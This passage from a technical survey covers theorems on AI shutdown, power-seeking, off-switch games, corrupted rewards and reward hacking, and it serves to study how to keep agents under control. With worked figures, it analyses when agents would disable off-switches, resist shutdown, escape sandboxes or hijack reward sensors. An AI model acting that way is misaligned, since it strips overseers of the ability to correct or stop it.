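The last column gives the relative increase in her chance of eventual success that would offset the extra risk. If her chance of success after a safe hour is 50%, five samples are worthwhile when they raise it above about 52%. If it is already above 96%, they can never be worthwhile, because she would need a chance of more than 100% to break even. Sampling more plans soon stops being worthwhile, since the risk keeps rising while the quality of the best plan levels off. Sampling is most worthwhile when short-term disaster is unlikely and the human's ordinary work leaves plenty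 of room for improvement. If her own hourly risk is 0.01%, five samples raise it to at most 0.05%, and a relative improvement of 0.04% is enough to break even.

The risk also builds up over time. If the AI ran a 4.9% risk of disaster every hour for 40 hours, the total risk would reach 87%, compared with 33% for the human alone. To justify that risk, the AI would have to make her about five times as likely to succeed if no disaster occurred. Byrnes explains that the AI can compare the benefits with the risks before each hour and take over only if it can prove that doing so raises her chance of success.

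Kosoy uses short plans because reports of success on a difficult task are hard to trust. Suppose the human has a 1% chance of real success and a 2% chance of being deceived into reporting success. If an AI plans the whole project at once and selects plans by their final report, it will choose a false success about two times out of three. Within one hour, the human is much less likely to become deceived, so an improvement in the human's forecast is probably real. The AI can then plan the next hour. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a reader relays Kosoy's explanation that this approach avoids the usual problem with repeated quantilization because it relies on the human as an oracle for expected utility.

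The calculation therefore assumes that she judges the dangers accurately. If she believes her hourly risk is 1% when it is really 5%, five samples could raise the risk to 23%. The calculation also assumes that the AI predicts her accurately enough. Even if both assumptions hold, the limits on the AI's plans may make it less capable. Kosoy accepts that such an AI could play chess much better than its user and still lose to an unconstrained program.

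### Treating anything new as a possible disaster

Kosoy's 2019 theorem applies to a finite list of worlds, each with a finite number of states. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list, which can include every world that a computer program could simulate. Because traps make a general regret bound impossible in this setting, Cohen and Hutter instead prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any particular kind of event.

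The agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It finds each policy's lowest expected reward across these models, then chooses the policy for which this worst-case value is highest. A mentor, who can be a human, can act on the agent's behalf. The agent is more likely to defer when the mentor might earn much more reward than it would, and it always defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

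The theorem applies to any event $E$ that a program could recognise from the record of actions, observations and rewards, within limits on time and memory that the designers choose. If $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world $\mu$, then

$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E)\ge 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

With at least this probability, either the mentor causes $E$ first or $E$ never happens. The designers don't need to know how to describe $E$, or even to have thought of it.

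The proof uses a double of the true world, a model that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. Both models predict what the agent sees before $E$ equally well, so the double's weight remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's weight. If the double is among the models that the agent keeps, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. This protection can fail only if misleading evidence reduces the true model's weight so much that the agent drops the double, and the bound limits the probability of that. The argument covers every event whose $c_E$ is at least a given value at once, because the protection against each one depends on the weight of the same true model.

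Covering complicated events takes extreme pessimism. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description, an event that adds 20 bits has a $c_E$ of about one in a million. If the true world has a weight of one half, the agent must keep enough models to cover all but about five billionths of the probability to hold the chance of failure below 1%. A program to recognise a coup or an engineered pandemic from raw observations would be far longer than 20 bits, and each further bit halves the probability the agent can ignore. The true world can also have a tiny weight at the start, which requires still more pessimism. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising that weight by first letting the mentor act alone for a while.

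An agent this pessimistic can also defer to the mentor over harmless events. A program can recognise the agent's millionth step, for example, so a model can predict that all reward stops there. If the agent still keeps that model when the step arrives, every policy has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent has to defer. To guarantee that such deferrals eventually stop, Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

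Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero, but they give no limit on how long either takes. The agent is practical to compute only when its set of models is very simple. They hope approximations will preserve the results, but they do not offer a tractable algorithm for a powerful agent.

The theorem also does not make the agent a copy of its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. That is useful here, but the agent can also turn something the mentor does occasionally into a habit, because the theorem protects only against the first occurrence of an event. Once the mentor has disabled the off switch for repairs, the theorem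 no longer protects against the agent disabling it for repairs. It still protects against the agent disabling the switch for the first time when no repair is under way, if the agent's observations show whether a repair is in progress.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies similar reasoning to a common training method, in which a system earns reward but is penalized for departing from a trusted policy. The penalty is the KL divergence, which grows when the system often does things that the trusted policy would rarely do. Developers may have only an imitation of the trusted policy, and an imitator that is unsure what a human would do tends to give some probability to actions she would almost never take. Suppose she would take a disastrous action one time in a million, but the imitator puts the chance at 1%. If a system always takes this action, the penalty is 13.8 when measured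 against the human but only 4.6 when measured against the imitator. A reward of 10 for the action would outweigh the second penalty but not the first.

The remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the human, and assigns the remaining probability to asking her for help. If the imitator considers enough models, the constraint on the system is at least as strong as one based on the human herself. The paper sums up this stricter rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". But there may be no policy close enough to this imitator, and the system may keep needing human oversight.

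### How much safety the human provides

An agent could be as safe as the human by letting her make every decision. These theorems show how it can instead take over much of the work while keeping most of that safety. They cover unlisted failures because they rely on an assumption about the human's behaviour, and she may avoid disasters that nobody has thought to describe.

The mentor doesn't have to recognise those disasters, either. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor who watches an agent and intervenes may not notice that a sequence of actions is leading to disaster. We might still trust her not to stumble into that sequence herself, because it is so complicated. Learning from what she does can therefore protect against failures that she would miss as a supervisor.

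Kosoy assumes that the advisor avoids traps in every state, including those only the agent would bring about. This is hardest to justify for states the advisor would never reach herself. For example, a person might press any key on a keyboard, so checking keystrokes one at a time would not stop the agent from typing a destructive program. The agent is safe only if the advisor would refuse to continue that program if she found it half-written. If she is never in that position, the agent has to rely on its hypotheses about what she would do.

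People also do dangerous things because they don't know the danger. Manufacturers produced CFCs for decades before chemists discovered that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. A careful advisor in 1950 would have seen no reason to avoid them, and neither would an agent that learned from her behaviour. The Hippocratic principle applies even if the advisor is unsafe, but its guarantee is correspondingly weaker. If she has a 60% chance of causing a disaster on her own, an AI with the same chance still satisfies the principle.

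## When does the objective itself make an agent accept being switched off?

An agent that learns from a mentor may leave its off-switch alone because the mentor never touches it. It would not need a mentor for this if its own objective gave it a reason to leave the switch alone, but most objectives give it a reason to interfere.

### Why most objectives favour staying on

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Stephen Omohundro set it out in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave it a standard form in 2012. Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these intermediate goals because they raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The usual candidates include surviving, acquiring resources, gaining information and keeping one's goals unchanged.

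The easiest case to argue is that an agent has reason to avoid shutdown. After an agent shuts down it can do nothing, so only one future remains open to it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the agent could usually bring about the same future by staying on and doing nothing. Staying on therefore keeps that option and adds others. Extra options never hurt an agent that maximises its expected score, and they often help it.

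In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turn this into a theorem about counting. They remove the rewards from a Markov decision process and ask which policies would be best under different reward functions.

For example, an agent might have to choose one of four end states, including shutdown, and stay there forever. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, it picks the state with the highest reward. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so shutdown has a one in four chance of being best. With 999 other end states, the chance is one in a thousand.

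The theorem applies to any reward function and does not assume random rewards. It considers every way of shuffling the function's rewards among the states. If a shuffle makes shutdown the best end state, swapping shutdown's reward with another end state's makes that other state best. The shuffles that favour shutdown therefore never outnumber those that favour other end states. With at least two other end states, they are a strict minority for some reward functions. For example, if four end states including shutdown have different rewards, 6 of the 24 shuffles favour shutdown.

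Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state $s$ by how well it could do from there, averaged over reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{*}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^{*}_R$ is the highest discounted total reward available from $s$, and the fraction converts it into a reward per step. The reward in $s$ itself doesn't count, because the agent can no longer affect it. If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent one step away from the three other end states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

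The action that leads to more power is not always the best one. In one example, it is best for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. The best action also depends on how much the agent values future rewards. An agent that cares only about its next reward ignores how many options lie beyond it. If it has to choose between shutdown and a corridor to the other three end states, each choice is best for half of random reward functions.

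*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends the power-seeking result from optimal policies to policies within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. The result therefore also applies to agents with good regret bounds.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches a similar conclusion without counting reward functions. In his model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or try to influence whether people press it. Under conditions that seem innocuous, the agent tries to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed, and tries to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed. Thornley also argues that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

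His third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to control the shutdown button. Say that an agent values staying on at 5 and shutdown at 2, and that people will press the button with probability 0.3 if it does nothing and 0.1 if it interferes. Interfering raises its expected score from 4.1 to 4.7, so it would give up as much as 0.6 to interfere. If it has to make that sacrifice ten steps in advance, an agent that discounts the future by 10% per step would give up at most 0.21, and one that discounts by 1% would give up as much as 0.54. Useful agents need patience for long tasks, and the same patience makes them willing to give up more to control the button.

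### What a count of objectives can predict

Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Real agents often see only part of their world, and learned policies are rarely optimal. Designers also try to choose good reward functions, although Turner and colleagues suspect that bad ones may be hard to avoid.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, thinks the designers' role undermines any forecast based on the count. Someone might help an old woman, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the true moral values among these four acts make something other than helping her the best act, but this gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to insult, mug or murder her.

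Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it only does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three end states elsewhere, random rewards favour Dreamland three times in four. Thorstad argues that if a sophisticated agent would value all nine states much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do, and if it would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep it harmless.

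This is a good objection to the count, but it weakens the conclusion about shutdown less. A delivery robot makes no deliveries in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has, and Thornley's argument applies to the robot without any counting.

Thorstad's other main objection concerns how strongly an agent would want power. He has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same point: agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the others. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to show that an agent wants power so much, and cares so little about the consequences, that it would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems don't come close to showing this. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that if we assume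 little about an agent's designers, we can predict only a few tendencies, such as keeping options open, preserving current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He proves that agents with unknown goals are more likely than not to choose more power over less, for several definitions of power. But he proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. An agent facing four possible outcomes, for example, could have one of two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

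| Agent's goal | Score from ruling one outcome out | Score from making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome; the other three are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Reach one good outcome; the other three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't predict which kind of power an agent will choose without knowing its goal. Prediction is easier when the agent has a good chance of near-total control, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for prediction in a world where many actors hold each other in check. He answers demands for exact probabilities by saying that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

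The two sides disagree mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and less about whether an agent would resist being switched off. Gallow's short list includes preserving options, and Thorstad accepts that the theorems concern shutdown avoidance, though he doubts that the models fit sophisticated agents. An objective chosen without considering shutdown is therefore unlikely to make an agent accept being switched off. But these theorems don't rule out a designer choosing an unusual objective that does.

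### Giving the robot the human's objective

The best candidate for such an objective comes from *assistance games*, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot both act to maximize a shared reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The robot starts out uncertain about those preferences and has to learn about them from what she does. The off-switch game is a very small assistance game in which she can only allow the robot's plan or press the switch.

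When the human is rational, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of two quantities:

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\big\}\ge 0$$

$U$ is again the plan's value to her. The left-hand quantity is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, because she allows good plans. The right-hand quantity is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once, because she stops bad plans.

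If a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once yields 2 on average and switching off yields 0. Waiting for a perfect human to decide yields 6 on average. The formula gives the smaller of 6 and 4, so disabling the switch would lower the robot's average payoff by 4.

If the human chooses wrongly with probability $p$, she stops a good plan with probability $0.6p$ and allows a bad one with probability $0.4p$. Either mistake loses 10, so waiting is worth $6-10p$. The robot stops waiting once $p$ exceeds 0.4, which is also the chance that it is wrong if it acts without waiting. When both mistakes lose the same amount, the robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself.

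The robot therefore tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident. As before, the last column below divides an average regret of 0.01 by the loss from disabling the switch, which gives an upper bound on how often the robot can disable it.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Cost of disabling the switch, with a perfect human | Human error rate above which it stops waiting | Highest probability of disabling that regret of 0.01 allows, with a perfect human |
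|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 40% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.001 | 0.01% | No limit |

A larger possible loss can make even a confident robot wait for the human. If a bad plan is worth −1,000 instead of −10, a robot that is 99% confident in its plan waits unless the human errs about half the time or more. But at 99.99% confidence, it stops waiting once she errs in about 1% of cases.

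Real people also make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting $\pi(U)$, the probability that the human allows a plan, rise smoothly with the plan's value. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to wait becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly her decision responds to the plan's value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. If the slope is zero, the robot has no incentive to wait for her decision, just as it would have no reason to let lightning strikes determine when it shuts down. Even when she decides perfectly, the incentive depends heavily on how uncertain the robot is about the plan's value. If the robot's belief has a mean of 2, the incentive is about 3.1 with a standard deviation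 of 10, but less than 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1.

### What happens when the robot has learned enough

As a robot in an assistance game learns, it loses its reason to wait for the human's decision. Suppose the robot starts out 60% confident that its plan is good and can watch how the human behaves elsewhere. Each observation is three times as likely if the plan is good as if it is bad. After three observations the robot is 97.6% confident, and it no longer waits for a human who errs 5% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers to the human because her decision gives it information about the plan, so it stops deferring once it has learned enough from other sources.

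A robot can lose its reason to wait for the human's decision without becoming certain about its reward. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average of its guesses were the truth. Uncertainty makes it wait only if it expects to learn something from the human's decision. The researchers also acknowledge that their game is limited because that decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, a robot might disable the switch, get the information from them, and then decide whether to go ahead.

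The defence is that a robot that ignores mistaken orders serves the human well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a large red off-switch. In the case with three observations, acting at once gives the human a better average result than waiting, if the robot's beliefs are accurate. The researchers also point out that the human would still be useful to a robot that knew her preferences perfectly, because she may know some fact about the world that the robot has missed.

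All of this assumes that the robot's beliefs are accurate, but an off-switch is most valuable when they are not. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 to the human, a bad one −10, and switching the robot off 0. The robot is 99% confident in its plans, but only 60% of them are good, and the human misjudges 5% of them. The robot calculates that acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it disables the switch. In fact, acting gives the human 2 on average, and waiting would have given her 5.5. The robot makes this mistake because its probabilities are wrong, even though it follows its objective and gives the truth a nonzero probability.

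Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes this criticism with examples in which programmers' errors in the robot's model of possible human values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues that obedience should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component, instead of the correctness of an entire prior and reward model. His argument suggests building proofs around the switch itself.

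Supporters of assistance games can answer that designers should make the robot more uncertain about what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too sure what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let her switch it off. But too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that received a noisy report of a customer's preferences produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately. This is sensible, but it does not answer Carey, whose examples are cases where designers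 tried to do that and failed.

### Facts that only one of them can see

The original game assumes that the human knows how good the plan is. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a robot may avoid shutdown even when it shares the objective of a perfectly rational human.

An example shows how this can happen. A robot is about to restart a server. It can see whether the server is old or new, but only the human knows whether a customer is using it. The four combinations are equally likely, and a restart has these values:

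| | Server idle | Server in use |
|---|---|---|
| Old server | +10 | −10 |
| New server | −2 | +6 |

If the robot always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the server's age. She allows restarts when the server is idle, which are worth 4 on average, and stops them when it is in use, for an overall average of 2. The two do better if the robot waits only when the server is old. She then knows that a request means an old server, so she can decide correctly, and those cases average 5. When the server is new, the robot restarts it without asking, which averages 2 even though half of those restarts do harm. The overall average rises to 3.5, the best they can do without talking to each other.

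If the robot could tell her the server's age, she would decide correctly in every case, the average would rise to 4, and the robot would always wait. Garber and colleagues find that better communication never lowers the best achievable score, but that a limited channel can make the robot defer less often. An overseer who wants a working off switch therefore can't assume that every improvement in communication will help.

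In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth questions the assumption that an AI will value what it could learn from the human. The off-switch theorem is closely related to I. J. Good's proof that free information never lowers expected utility for an agent that maximises it. An AI that makes decisions in some other way may not value information. For example, an AI that judges each option by its worst outcome would switch itself off rather than wait for a human who might allow a bad plan, even if she hardly ever did. Information is also rarely free. At 99% confidence, even a perfect veto is worth only 0.1 to the robot in the earlier example, so the robot would act without waiting if waiting lowered its utility by 0.2. Neth also argues that an AI that does value learning may still fail to learn what people prefer.

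Even if a robot always waited, someone would still have to press the switch. Conitzer observes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that people may struggle to judge whether an AI is dangerous and may keep it running because they enjoy the benefits.

### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer explores an objective in which the AI's main goal is to shut itself down and its second goal, if it can't, is to do useful work. This would not rely on human judgement in the same way. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have made a similar proposal. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers around a program. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any AI with a worrying ability can get out and reach a shutdown button. The outer one is as strong as possible. For example, the developers might set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. An AI that gained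 free access to the internet would visit that page, while a weaker AI couldn't reach it and would get on with its work.

This objective brings problems of its own. The AI might destroy a great deal in the course of shutting itself down, or first build other AIs to make sure that it stays off. Conitzer gives an informal theorem that developers will never create a dangerous AI, provided four assumptions hold:

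- For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer presents these assumptions as demanding. The one about escaping requires the designers to anticipate every dangerous ability when they build the inner sandbox, so the proof still depends on a list of dangers, even though the objective refers only to shutdown and useful work.

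The theorem in the off-switch game treats every way of escaping oversight, from cutting a wire to deceiving the human, as the same move, so nobody has to list them. But the theorem includes the switch only because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it in the model. A general regret bound for assistance games would not need a switch, but anyone using that bound to limit tampering would still have to model the switch and the person who presses it to work out how much regret tampering causes.

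## Can an objective be written so that every serious failure scores badly?

A regret bound rules out only failures that lower the score. The implicit approach is meant to cover failures that nobody has listed, so it needs an objective under which all of them score badly. Such an objective is hard to write, and even a good one helps little if the agent receives the wrong score.

### When the agent receives the wrong score

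Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

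In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1. The same model covers a bug in the scoring program, a deceived supervisor, and an agent that hijacks its own reward channel. Everitt and colleagues calculate regret from the true reward, so a robot in the shower can have a perfect observed reward and very high regret.

Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when the agent can't rule out any reward function or any corruption function. Let $\text{Reg}(\pi)$ be the regret of policy $\pi$ in whichever possible world is worst for it. Then every policy satisfies

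$$\text{Reg}(\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'}\text{Reg}(\pi')$$

No policy can therefore do more than halve the worst-case regret of the worst policy there is.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in some world earns 90 and the worst earns 10. In the mirror world, a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$, and the corruption function first flips it back to $r$, then corrupts it as in the original world. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns 70 in the first, it earns 30 in the second. The best policy in each world earns 90, so the agent's regrets are 20 and 60. Whatever the agent does, the two regrets add up to 80, the same as the worst policy's regret, so at least one of them is 40 or more.

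The robot can't solve the problem by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. Designers therefore have to assume something about how the reward can go wrong.

An agent can still do badly even if we assume that some states are safe, such as those in the laboratory, and that at most $q$ of the other $n$ "risky" states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues make the agent's task easier by also assuming that there are no traps, that the agent can stay in any state it likes, and that many states have high true rewards. They consider one Bayesian agent that maximises observed reward and another that maximises true reward, using what it observes only as evidence. If $q$ is at least 2, both agents can have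 a long-run average regret of $1-1/n$, or 0.99 with 100 risky states.

The second agent fails even though it has the right objective. Once it has seen every state, it settles in the one that looks best given its beliefs. But it would have observed the same rewards in another possible world, where that state is corrupt and nearly worthless. The agent does as well as possible on average over its prior, but very badly in that world.

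The guarantee returns if the agent can learn about a state without being in it. Normally an agent observes a state's reward only while it is there, so it can't discover that the shower's reward is false. A robot that can ask someone in the kitchen about the shower could find out. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if, for every state, it can get information about that state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, the agent accepts the majority answer, which is correct because only $q$ states are corrupt. Average regret then falls to zero over time.

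The proof gives a very loose upper limit on how long this learning takes, because the agent explores at random. For the tiny world from the earlier UCRL2 example, with 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 20, the limit is about $8\times10^{44}$ steps.

Assistance games may not satisfy the condition, because the human's actions mostly give the robot information about states she can reach from where she is. In one of the paper's examples, a robot always misreads the human's actions in one state and concludes that she wants to stay there. Everitt and colleagues expect better results from stories, which can describe any state, and from careful human evaluations in the laboratory. Majority voting works against faulty sensors, but it doesn't help if a biased supervisor gives the same wrong answer everywhere.

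An agent with only ordinary rewards can still limit the damage by quantilizing, which means visiting every state, picking one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and staying there. If a fraction $f$ of all states are corrupt, the best threshold is $1-\sqrt f$. Under the same easy-world assumptions, at least a fraction $\sqrt f$ of the states are above this threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most $f/\sqrt f=\sqrt f$. Average regret is then at most $1-(1-\sqrt f)^2$.

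| Share of states that are corrupt | Observed reward required | Highest chance of settling in a corrupt state | Limit on average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 32% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| 1 in a million | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.002 |

To bring the chance in the third column down to one in a million, at most one state in a trillion could be corrupt.

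These theorems require a limit on how many states are corrupt, and somebody has to justify that limit, even though the theorems don't require a list of the ways to tamper with a reward. The limit is harder to justify for more capable agents because they can find more ways to interfere with their reward, so a limit that is right for a house robot may be wrong for its successor.

### When the designer leaves something out

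Even if the agent receives exactly the reward the designer wrote, that reward may be only a rough version of what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. An agent can then raise its proxy reward while lowering the true reward by switching from one of these policies to the other.

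Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot always cleans a given room or never does, but hackable if it can choose at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 40% of the time, scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. If it instead cleans only the attic, half the time, its proxy score rises to 0.5 while its true reward falls to 0.5.

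Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite Markov decision process. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's expected score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Outside those two cases, two such sums rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, even within a small region of similar policies, so considering only policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best proxy score doesn't help. But for a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

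Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always conflict somewhere with a reward that captures broad human values. They also say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts every reversal, however small, and includes policies that no agent is likely to find. For example, a dishwashing robot could do far more good by solving climate change, but it won't discover how while learning to wash dishes.

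The implicit approach only needs a proxy on which every serious failure lowers the score enough. The proxy doesn't have to be unhackable, and it can still misjudge many other policies. The cleaning robot's proxy doesn't meet this condition because the designer left out the kitchen, so flooding the kitchen doesn't lower the score.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues propose a looser definition. They start with a trusted reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward when the agent follows that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a reward function repaired with its method is not hackable in this sense. Like Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, this standard requires only that the agent do no worse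 than a baseline, so its value depends on how safe the reference policy is. It also applies only to the policy that maximises the proxy, and an agent with small regret may follow a different one.

### What a reward function cannot express

Most regret bounds use rewards that depend only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that such rewards cannot express some tasks. This holds for each of the three ways the paper specifies a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions.

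Suppose a robot passes two doors and should lock both or neither. If both policies are optimal, the rewards for locking the two doors must add up to zero. Neither reward can be positive, or the robot would do better by locking only that door. So both rewards are zero, and locking just one door is also optimal. The designer can fix this by recording in the state what the robot did at the first door, so that the reward can penalise a mismatch. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and colleagues later resolved one of their counterexamples by building a richer state.

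In another counterexample, two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so they get the same score under every reward function. The difference can still matter for safety. One robot might cut the wire if a technician reached for the switch, while another would not. If no technician ever reaches for it in the designer's model, the two robots have the same regret.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study requirements about what an agent *could* do. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, but it has to keep the option open. A requirement that people always be able to switch the agent off has the same form, since it applies even if nobody ever does.

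Skalse and Abate prove that for any such requirement in any one known environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies correctly. But if the requirement really depends on how the environment works, no single reward function does so in every environment. Cutting a cable might disable the switch in one building and do nothing in another, so it has to score badly only in the first. For a known building, the designer can mark every state in which the switch no longer works. Skalse and Abate object that listing these states is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of the environment, when the purpose of reinforcement learning is to handle unknown ones. It also means listing the failures in advance, which the implicit approach was supposed to avoid.

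An objective can avoid this limit if it depends on how the world works as well as on what happens in it. An agent with several hypotheses about the building could then work out, under each one, whether cutting the cable disables the switch. Skalse and Abate define rewards of this kind and outline a way to learn from them. So the theorem rules out ordinary reward functions but not the implicit approach. However, bounds such as UCRL2's would have to be extended to this kind of objective.

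Strict priorities raise a similar problem. A designer may want a working switch to take priority over any amount of useful work, as in Nayebi's corrigible agent. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in degenerate cases, no single reward function ranks all policies this way. Suppose a working switch is worth 1,000 points and the task at most 1. A policy that disables the switch once in 10,000 runs loses 0.1 points on average, so it scores higher overall if it gains more than 0.1 on the task. A larger weight makes such trades rarer but can't eliminate them.

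It also makes the task harder to learn. Many regret bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, so a designer who gives the switch 1,000 times the weight of the task has to fit the whole task into about a thousandth of the range. An average regret of 0.01 would then limit tampering to about 1% of runs but guarantee nothing about the task.

The theorem is about ranking all policies, including bad ones. It is easier to write a reward that only has to rank the best policy first. Skalse and Abate show that any fixed policy that doesn't act at random is optimal under some reward function. They prefer the stricter test of ranking every policy because agents in complex environments rarely find the best one, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they do find.

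### Inferring the objective from a person

Kosoy would rather have the AI infer the objective from the user than have a designer write it. But any behaviour fits many objectives. A chess player who loses may have been trying to win and played badly, or trying to lose and played well. Her goal might even be to do exactly what she does, in which case she always succeeds. According to Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that inferring a utility function from behaviour alone is essentially impossible.

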